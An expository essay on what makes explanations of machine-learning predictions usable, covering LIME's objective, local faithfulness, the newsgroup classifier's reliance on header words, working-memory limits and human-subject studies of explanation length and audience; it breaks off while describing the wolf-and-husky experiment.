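# What makes an explanation of a machine-learning prediction usable: interpretability for its audience and local faithfulness

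## What is asked of an explanation of a prediction

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the most common approach, a training algorithm uses many inputs paired with their correct outputs to produce a model that can predict the output for a new input. For example, one model takes a CT scan and returns the probability that it shows a tumour, while another takes a loan application and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. A single input is called an instance, written x. The variables the model uses are its features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan or the number of times each word occurs in a document. If f is the model, f(x) is its prediction for the instance. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, f(x) is usually the probability that x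 belongs to a particular class.

People call a model a black box when they can give it inputs and see its predictions but cannot follow how it produces them. The model may be secret, but even an engineer who can see every number inside a neural network may have no idea how any of them relates to a refused loan.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an instance relate to the model's prediction. Its first example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. Such a weight, which measures how much one variable contributed to a prediction, is called an attribution. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues,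 2019) reports that attributions had become the most popular way to explain single predictions by the end of the decade.

People want explanations for different reasons. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton gives the example of a person refused a loan, who may want to make a stronger application next time or contest a false premise behind the refusal. A court that uses predictions of reoffending has to worry about racial discrimination, and an accuracy figure offers little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations matter for trust, and they distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it.

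Lipton is suspicious of the word "trust". If it only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and an explanation serves no purpose. That objection holds as long as the accuracy figure measures what the user cares about. Lipton himself gives an example where it does not. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, a classifier can learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new photographs from the same set.

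### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in 20 newsgroups, a collection researchers have long used to compare text classifiers. Scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* describes it as around 18,000 posts to internet discussion groups on 20 topics. By default, each post includes its header, its signature and any quotations from earlier posts. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell the posts on Christianity from those on atheism by their words. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out posts, which were not used in training.

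However, the explanation of one of its predictions prominently featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to religion or atheism. "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so it was a very good predictor of that class in the training data.

The held-out test could not expose the problem, because the held-out posts carried the same headers. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, repeats the exercise with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), which scored 92.4%. There "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of the test posts, but only twice in posts on Christianity. Scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warns that headers such as NNTP-Posting-Host distinguish almost every group in the collection, not just these two. Removing the headers does not fully solve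 the problem, because the support vector machine then used the names of people who posted a lot.

To estimate how much the misleading words hurt the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages in each class from outside the newsgroups. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of these words from the data by hand.

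| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would pick the worse one. The gap of nearly 12 points between them on the same web pages is a better measure of how much words like "Posting" hurt accuracy than the full drop from 94% to 57%, because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in more than their headers.

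This is a fair answer to Lipton's objection, and I think it was the best one available in 2016, but it works only if the reader knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

Looking at raw predictions does not seem to be enough. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, participants went through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing the problem.

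### Interpretability and local faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues call two properties of an explanation essential. The first is that it must be interpretable, meaning it gives its reader a qualitative understanding of how the input variables relate to the prediction. They add that this depends on who the reader is and on the reader's limitations. No type of model is therefore interpretable in itself. A linear model, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, is easy to read with five variables but practically unreadable with thousands.

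An explanation must also be locally faithful (their term is "local fidelity"), meaning that it must match how the model behaves near the instance being explained. They require only a local match because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would often have to be a complete description of it. They also ask that a method work for any model, treating it as a black box, and that it offer some global view of the model's behaviour.

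An explanation can be interpretable without being locally faithful. Suppose a lender refuses a loan and tells the applicant, "Your income is too low for this loan." Anyone can understand that. But suppose an engineer doubles the income in a copy of the application and the model's predicted probability of repayment hardly changes, whereas changing the postcode changes it a great deal. The explanation is then unfaithful, because it attributes the refusal to income when income has little effect on the model's prediction for this applicant.

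Suppose the applicant instead reads, "Component 14 was 2.3, which lowered your score by 0.9." The model computes component 14 from thirty fields of the form, and changing it shifts the score as stated. This explanation is faithful, but the applicant learns nothing from it, though the engineer who designed component 14 might find it clear.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), tries to make explanations both interpretable and locally faithful by fitting a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single instance. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *LIME*, calls the small model a local surrogate model. To understand the idea, he suggests forgetting the training data and imagining having only the black box and being able to probe it as often as one likes.

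For text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Perturb the instance. LIME makes altered copies of the document, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Query the model. LIME gives each copy to f and records the prediction.
3. Weight the copies. Those close to the original count for more and those far away for less.
4. Fit a short linear model. LIME looks for a few words, and a weight for each, that reproduce the recorded predictions as well as possible, with errors on close copies costing the most.

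The weights from the last step are the attributions that the reader sees. The method removes words, which a person can understand, even if the model first converts them into less readable numbers.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole aim as one expression:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of model f's prediction for the instance x. G is a family of candidate surrogates, such as all linear models, and g is one member of it. "Argmin" means the g that minimises the quantity in brackets. πₓ measures closeness to x and so defines the neighbourhood. L measures how unfaithful g is to f within that neighbourhood, and Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for instance the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree. The formula therefore accounts for local faithfulness through L and interpretability through Ω.

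For their linear version they define L as a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, z is a copy in the form that f takes as input, and z′ is the same copy as a string of ones and zeros recording which words are present. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

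This small example of the arithmetic uses the sentence "I hate this movie" and its altered copies, both from Ribeiro's blog post. The predictions in the table are invented. The closeness weights are calculated from the formula using cosine distance (based on the angle between two word vectors) and σ = 0.25.

| Copy | z′ (I, hate, this, movie) | Closeness weight | Predicted probability of "negative review" |
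|---|---|---|---|
| I hate this movie | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| I hate movie | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| I this movie | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| I hate | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| I movie | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Suppose the explanation may contain only one word. The best choice is "hate" with a weight of 0.95, which leaves a weighted squared error of about 0.006. The next best word, "I", leaves an error of 0.52. The surrogate then predicts 0.95 if the sentence contains "hate" and 0 otherwise. It describes the classifier's behavior well near this sentence, but would describe its handling of film reviews in general very poorly.

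In their simulated experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation and allowed ten words. They impose the limit, K, by setting Ω(g) to infinity for any g with more than K non-zero weights. The method therefore looks for the most faithful surrogate within a length fixed beforehand, rather than trading fidelity against interpretability as their presentation of the objective suggests. Finding the exact optimum would take too much computation, so LIME first selects K words with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

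A reader can check this kind of surrogate against the model. In the blog post's newsgroup example, the random forest assigns a post a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism class, and the explanation gives "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31, and Ribeiro reports a result close to that. One successful deletion is weak evidence for the surrogate as a whole, but it tests what matters, which is how the model responds when the input changes.

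The objective does not require g to be linear. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, keep the same L but use a decision tree for g, with the tree's depth as Ω. A tree can express interactions, such as a patch of an image that matters only when another patch is present. For a photograph to which Inception assigned a probability of 0.479 for "table lamp", the linear surrogate gave 0.626 and the tree gave 0.431. The tree was also closer for the two other classes they tried on that photograph. These errors were measured only on the unaltered photograph, so they are weak evidence of whether the tree approximates the network better across the neighbourhood.

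### Where the demands came from

Researchers were fitting readable models to unreadable ones by 1996, when Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm queries a neural network as a black box and grows a decision tree to imitate it. They judged the trees by accuracy, comprehensibility and fidelity, and defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Across four datasets, including heart disease and voting in the US Congress, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. They found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they used tree size as a proxy.

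TREPAN differs from LIME mainly in scope, because it produces one tree for the whole network. At 85.7% fidelity, that tree disagrees with the network on about one example in seven, and the case a reader cares about may be one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues regard imitating a model around a single instance as much more feasible. They also claim that earlier methods of this type, including TREPAN, did not explicitly account for human cognitive limits. That seems a little unfair to Craven and Shavlik, who capped their trees at 15 internal nodes and described the cap as a way to control comprehensibility.

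In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Interpretable Models*, Rüping (2006) treats interpretability as subjective, depending on a user's education, patience and habits. He names three goals that sometimes compete: understandability, accuracy and efficiency. Efficiency matters because users have limited time to inspect a model. He illustrates why understandability is not enough with the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly", which is very easy to understand but false. He points out that one can always produce a trivial hypothesis that anyone can grasp but that has no connection to the data.

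Shi and colleagues adopt Rüping's three goals but prefer the term "fidelity" to "accuracy", because they say readers confuse accuracy with the performance of the original model. The terms also differ in meaning. Accuracy in Rüping's sense is how well a model matches the data, whereas fidelity is how well an explanation matches a model, which may itself be wrong about the data. The two conflict in the case of the newsgroup classifier. A faithful explanation has to give weight to "Posting", while one that left it out in favour of words about religion would be closer to the truth about the subject but would misrepresent the classifier.

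Murdoch and colleagues keep both relations. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the underlying relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, or faithfulness, is the degree to which an interpretation objectively captures what the model has learned. They want both to be high because they want to learn about the world from the model, and a bad model is of little use for that. Someone auditing a model has less reason to insist on predictive accuracy, since a faithful explanation of a bad model lets the auditor discover that it is bad.

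Their remaining requirement is relevancy, meaning that an interpretation must provide "insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". Ribeiro and colleagues had already made interpretability depend on the audience, but a reader can understand an explanation and still have no use for it. If a loan applicant is told that the model refused her because of her age, the explanation is short, clear and perhaps faithful, but it doesn't help her with her next application. The same explanation could be very useful to a lawyer preparing a discrimination claim.

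## How much a reader can take in

Anyone can inspect every weight of a linear model and recompute its prediction exactly. But when hundreds or thousands of variables contribute significantly to a prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect any user to understand why the model made it.

A reader can inspect each part of a sum without understanding the total. Suppose a classifier scores a post by adding up small positive contributions from 2,000 words. Each weight shows how far the score would fall without that word. But to understand why the score is high, the reader needs to know about all 2,000, because the ten largest make up only 4% of it. If the top ten made up 90%, the reader could ignore the other 1,990 and lose little. A model becomes unreadable when many of its weights matter, so the number of non-zero weights is only a rough guide to difficulty.

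This argument is convincing for thousands of variables, but it doesn't say where between five and a thousand a reader gives up.

### Complexity and the cap K

Ribeiro and colleagues describe Ω, the penalty in LIME's objective, as a measure of "complexity (as opposed to interpretability)". Ω rises as the surrogate gets harder to read, while interpretability falls. More importantly, a program can compute Ω from the surrogate alone, by counting weights or the levels of a tree, whereas interpretability also depends on the reader.

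A linear surrogate with six non-zero weights has an Ω of six whether its variables are words or coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers that many language models compute with in place of a word. Hardly anyone could read the embedding version. Ω also can't be used to compare different types of surrogate. A decision tree of depth four and a linear surrogate with four non-zero weights both have an Ω of four. The tree can contain 15 tests, but a reader following one prediction goes through at most four of them, which may be easier or harder than adding up four weights.

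For text, LIME penalizes a surrogate's complexity only if it uses more than K words. If K is ten, surrogates with three words and with ten both have a penalty of zero, so the penalty doesn't stop LIME from adding a fourth word that reduces the error only slightly. The length of the explanation therefore mostly reflects the chosen value of K, and a reader who sees ten words shouldn't conclude that the model relied on ten.

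Ribeiro and colleagues used a K of six, rather than ten, when they asked people to choose between two classifiers. They also limited each person to six posts, because people have limited patience for reading explanations as well as limited capacity to understand each one. They suggest K could be as large as the user can handle, or could vary from instance to instance, but leave this to future work. Their results don't show that six or ten is the right value for K.

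### What working memory can and cannot settle

Research on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, might offer a better-founded cap. The classic paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), covers several human limits that seem to lie near seven and argues at length that they are not the same limit.

When people had to say which of several tones they had just heard, they could reliably tell apart only about six pitches. Miller measures this limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. He concludes that immediate memory is limited instead by the number of items, which he calls chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits in total. A random English word carries about ten bits, so if memory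 held a fixed number of bits, people would remember only two or three words. In an experiment by Hayes, they remembered about five, compared with about nine binary digits.

What counts as a chunk depends on what a person has learned. Someone new to Morse code hears every dot and dash separately, but with practice hears letters, then words. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith trained himself to convert groups of binary digits into single numbers, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Miller admits the concept is vague, since one could also describe five remembered words as 15 speech sounds.

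K is hard to derive from memory research because it counts variables, while memory capacity is measured in chunks. In the newsgroup explanations, "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" are three variables. A reader who knows the header line they come from can treat them as one chunk, but other readers see three unrelated words.

The number seven is also in doubt. A 2004 paper on expert memory by Gobet and Clarkson, listed on the teaching page *George Miller Experiment*, suggests in its subtitle that the number is four, or perhaps two. Miller himself suspected that the recurrence of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

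The memory experiments also differ a lot from reading an explanation. Hayes read his lists aloud at one item per second, and participants had to reproduce them from memory. An explanation stays on the screen, so the reader can go back to it. Memory becomes a constraint when the reader has to combine several parts at once, for example to judge whether three words in favour of a class outweigh four against it. The research therefore supports the claim that nobody can combine thousands of contributions in their head, and it gives designers a reason to use units that readers already know, but it doesn't support a cap of seven.

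### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite Miller to show that there is some limit on how much people can take in, but argue that only experiments on explanations can show how long an explanation should be. They used decision sets, which are lists of rules that each match a condition to an outcome. The reader looks for the rule whose condition holds and reads off the outcome. In one example, the condition "rainy and grumpy or calm" leads to "dairy or vegetables".

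To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, the researchers invented aliens, with a new one for every question. In the recipe domain the rules described an alien's food preferences, and in the clinical domain they described which drugs suited its symptoms. Participants did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** choose a recommendation that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
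- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the answer to that check changes when one fact about the alien changes.

The researchers varied the size of the decision set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and the number of times a condition appeared (2 to 5). A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Some versions defined each concept once on a separate line and then used its name, while others wrote out the conditions in full each time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much the same team, gives an example in which "windy" means "checking the news or coughing".

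The researchers ran six experiments, testing three types of variation in each of two domains. They recruited 150 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Only 367 of these 900 people remained in the analysis, mainly because the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time participants took to answer correctly.

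| Change to the decision set | Clinical domain (seconds) | Recipe domain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The effect of length was significant in only one domain after a correction for the number of tests. (Their text identifies this as the recipe domain, although the p-values they report are smaller for the clinical one.)

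Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time by making each rule shorter, but the names slowed people down. The definitions added an average of three lines, which at about one second per line explains only a small part of the delay. Miller's account of Smith's experiments suggests another reason. When Smith gave people five or ten minutes to learn a way of recoding digits, their memory improved less than expected, apparently because the translation has to be almost automatic before it helps. Lage's participants met new definitions in each question and had no time to learn them. They had to remember an arbitrary definition and look it up again, so the name was an extra item rather than a chunk. Lage and colleagues leave open whether more familiar concepts would have a different effect. They probably would, especially if "windy" is typical of the names participants were given.

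None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers think the changes affected response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. If readers had a time limit, they would expect the changes to cause errors. Participants did make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and in most of the experiments they also took significantly longer to answer them. This matters for someone refused a loan, who would naturally ask what would have happened if something in the application had been different.

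For LIME and similar methods, this result shows that a plain count is a poor measure of complexity. An Ω that gave equal weight to a line, a repeated condition and a new definition would badly misstate how hard an explanation is to read. Lage and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had worked to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, the change that mattered least here. The exact times in seconds are less useful, because the decision sets were written by hand and the researchers excluded more than half of their recruits from the analysis, so the times come from people who were already fairly good at the task.

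### Showing people the weights

An explanation that people can follow quickly does not necessarily help them make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They argue that researchers cannot set or measure interpretability directly, and can only change factors such as the number of features and then measure what people do.

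Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two features, bathrooms and square footage. For others, it used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some saw the weights (the "clear" condition), while others saw only the prediction (the "black-box" condition). The clear two-feature model was simple enough to write on a napkin:

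price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

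The results for simulating the model were mostly as expected. People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions better than anyone else. Those who saw the clear eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. Their own price estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and the least accurate, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. Eight visible weights were too many for these readers, which suggests that the limit is far below Ribeiro and colleagues' "hundreds or thousands". The task may exaggerate the problem, since using eight weights takes a lot of mental arithmetic that someone who only wants the main reason for a price doesn't need to do.

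In the first experiment, people who saw a clear two-feature model kept their estimates no closer to its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model, which was more accurate than they were.

The experiment included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People in the clear conditions, who could see that weight, stayed closer to this inflated price than people in the black-box conditions. This was the most surprising result, since seeing the weight might be expected to help people notice the problem.

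In a less extreme case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model. The apartment sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. A comparison group with no model estimated the price more accurately than people who had one.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of clear models on correcting the three-bathroom error |
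|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to a tenth | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people saw a warning | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

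The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. This measure, called weight of advice, is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ and u₂ are the person's first and final estimates and m is the model's prediction. It equals 1 for someone who adopts the model's prediction and 0 for someone who ignores it. Again, people gave no more weight to the clear two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box.

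Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that clear models made people worse at correcting errors because of information overload, with the numbers on the screen distracting them from the odd features of the apartment. The effect may have disappeared in the third experiment because participants had already estimated the price themselves, which made them more likely to have noticed those features. Anchoring might also contribute, since participants in the first two experiments could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they gave their final estimate, and people with a clear model tended to guess high.

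The fourth experiment removed that guess and showed half the participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the error less than people with the black-box model. With the message, the difference was no longer significant, either for the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.996) or for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

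The result fits their explanation, but "overload" may be too strong a word. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the clear version added just two weights and a constant to the screen. People in the earlier experiments had simulated that model better than any other, which is hard to reconcile with overload. The price per bathroom may instead have given people a reason to accept the high figure. The researchers had suggested before the first experiment that people may follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions. A warning about the bathrooms would weaken that reason too, so the fourth experiment can't show which explanation is right.

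Under either account, an explanation can be short enough for people to reproduce the model's calculation and still make them worse at noticing when the calculation goes wrong, so no limit on length prevents this problem. The evidence comes only from laypeople doing one prediction task, and the researchers note that results might differ for professionals or other types of model. They suggest flagging unusual inputs and hiding the model's internals until the user asks for them.

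### When more explanation works better

So far, shorter explanations have mostly looked better. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues questioned this before LIME existed, in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They were reacting to commercial products such as Pandora, a music service that explained each recommendation in one sentence, and worried that such simple explanations keep people from understanding a system well enough to correct it.

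They distinguish two ways of simplifying an explanation. Soundness, or "nothing but the truth", is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system. Completeness, or "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation describes. Replacing a complicated model with a simpler one reduces soundness, while leaving out some of the reasons reduces completeness. LIME does both, because it replaces the model with a linear surrogate and then limits the surrogate to K variables. Ω measures only the size of the simplified explanation, so a reader can't tell from it whether soundness or completeness was reduced.

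Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, chose artists from those listeners' histories and then selected songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computing background each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen each song. The most sound explanations showed examples of the actual trees, less sound ones showed one tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound showed a tree with a single feature. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and added information such as a diagram of the whole process.

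Three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender came from people who received the longest explanations, which were both highly sound and highly complete. Most people who received the medium version scored among the lowest, although the researchers had expected it to work best as a compromise between detail and simplicity.

People whose explanations were sound but incomplete, showing the real trees but little else, were among those who understood the recommender worst. Participants with highly sound explanations focused so much on the trees that they looked at the process diagram only about half as often as people with the single-feature version. However, the three lowest trust ratings came from people with complete but unsound explanations, which simplified the trees. One of them could not see why the explanation kept returning to loudness and never mentioned energy "or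 like, anything else".

This is a real objection to treating brevity as the goal, but the study supporting it is small. It had 17 participants in groups of four or five, and the researchers describe it as qualitative. No group received explanations that were both unsound and incomplete, which is probably the best description of a one-sentence recommendation. Participants also had up to two hours to learn how a whole system worked, whereas Lage's participants answered each question as quickly as they could without making mistakes. A longer explanation may well suit someone trying to understand and correct a recommender, but still burden someone checking a single prediction.

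The amount of detail can also affect how much people trust and rely on software. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision-support software by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the software too much, while short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

Recent work suggests that the amount of detail matters less than how it is presented. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compares summaries with detailed explanations of training data, and explanations shown all at once with ones that reveal more on request. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries did. People who could open the details step by step processed significantly more content than people with summaries but reported a similar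 mental load. This supports Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' suggestion to hide a model's internals until someone asks for them. Instead of using a single fixed K, a designer could, for example, show three words first and the next seven on request.

Participants in the 2026 study preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable to use, but the researchers warn that a summary can be easy to use without being adequate. A designer who chose K by asking readers which length they liked would probably set it too low.

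## Who the reader is and what they need the explanation for

The right length for an explanation depends on what the reader already knows and what they want to do. Ribeiro and colleagues make interpretability depend on the audience, but a complete definition also has to include the task. An explanation is interpretable for a given audience and task if people in that audience can use it to do the task well enough.

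*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, similarly describes interpretability as a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. Researchers can test for this match by asking people to guess a model's predictions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine-learning practitioners may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable, arrows between variables that depend directly on each other, and a table of probabilities for each node. Suppose a network for flu has arrows from "flu" to "sneezing" and from "flu" to "headache", and no others. A practitioner can work out that, once someone is known to have flu, knowing whether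 they are sneezing doesn't change the probability that they have a headache. A reader who has never seen such a diagram would probably miss this, and might read the arrows as a sequence of events. A list of symptoms with a weight for each is much easier to follow.

The example is plausible, but Ribeiro and colleagues offer no experiment to support it, and they don't say what the practitioner needs the explanation for. She can't use the list to find out whether a headache matters less in a patient who is also sneezing, because the list gives each symptom a single fixed weight. But the list is probably quicker for her too if she only wants to check that the model doesn't use the patient's ID number.

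The word "laypeople" also covers people who are experts in the subject of the prediction. The doctor who receives the flu prediction may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows far more about flu than the machine-learning practitioner does, and she needs that knowledge to judge whether the listed symptoms justify the prediction.

### Separating what people know from what they need

Researchers have usually sorted readers of explanations by expertise, from novice to expert, or by role, such as model builder or user of its predictions. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that both schemes fail to separate what people know from what they need. The role of "model consumer", for example, covers both doctors and patients, who have very different medical knowledge. An auditor may want the same detail about individual predictions as a developer but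 lack the developer's training.

Their framework describes knowledge and needs separately. It has three types of knowledge:

- **Formal** knowledge comes from prolonged education, such as the mathematics behind a model.
- **Instrumental** knowledge is knowing how to apply theory and use tools, and comes from practice.
- **Personal** knowledge comes from a person's own life and culture, and is hard to write down.

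Each type of knowledge can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, which Suresh and colleagues call the milieu. A loan applicant may have no formal knowledge of lending but know that the gap in her employment record was parental leave. She may also know that banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, and this could help her see why a model's use of postcodes is suspicious.

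The framework divides needs into three levels. The highest level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. The second has seven more immediate objectives, including debugging the model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on a prediction and contesting a decision. The third consists of specific tasks, which can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination can help an applicant contest a refusal and help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model's recommendation.

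Applied to one refused loan, the framework might give the following picture.

| Reader | What they probably know | Objective | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model works, but perhaps little about lending | Fix errors | Which features produced the prediction, including ones that only engineers can read |
| Loan officer | Lending, and how applicants usually repay | Decide whether to follow the prediction | Whether the reasons make sense for this applicant |
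| Applicant | Her own circumstances | Contest the refusal or apply again | Which of her data counted against her, and what would change the result |
| Regulator | The law on lending | Check compliance | Whether the model treats groups of applicants unlawfully |

The second and third columns can vary independently. If the applicant is a machine-learning engineer, she still needs to know what would change the result, but she may be happy to read the answer in a table of weights. Roughly, a reader's knowledge determines the form an explanation should take, and their goal determines which facts about the model it should include.

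Knowledge of one subject can also carry over to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for an introduction to AI but already knew from experience with other clinical technology that its output would be imperfect, and could propose test cases for it. Ranking them as AI novices would overlook this knowledge.

The framework comes from a review of the literature, so it can't show which explanation works best for whom. Its nine combinations of knowledge and seven objectives produce 63 situations, far too many for a designer to address separately. It is more useful for planning experiments, because researchers who use it have to specify whom they are recruiting and what those people are trying to do.

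### The 2016 experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their explanations on people in three experiments. The first two used the newsgroup classifiers, and the participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning.

In the first experiment, participants saw posts with the two classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world. One was the original and the other was the cleaned version, which did better on the new web pages. The researchers tested four combinations of explanation method and post selection, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the words that contribute most until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by an algorithm called submodular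 pick, which selects a few posts whose explanations together cover many important words with little repetition.

Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four arrangements. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better when the algorithm chose the posts. How well readers judge a model therefore depends on both the explanations and which predictions they see explained.

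The explanations were a better guide than held-out accuracy, which was higher for the original classifier. But no group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped beyond reading the posts.

In the second experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten participants each saw ten posts, with up to ten words in each explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. For each participant, the researchers trained a new classifier without the marked words, then showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round brought the number of classifiers to 250.

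The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which participants had never seen. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. People removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts, compared with 157 when the choice was random. At least half of the users selected 174 of those 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that users were converging on similar, correct models. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since people can share a mistake, but the improvement on the web pages supports their interpretation. The participants didn't need to know how a support vector machine works, because they knew which words relate to religion. The same procedure would probably fail with crowd workers if the explanations listed laboratory measurements.

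For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

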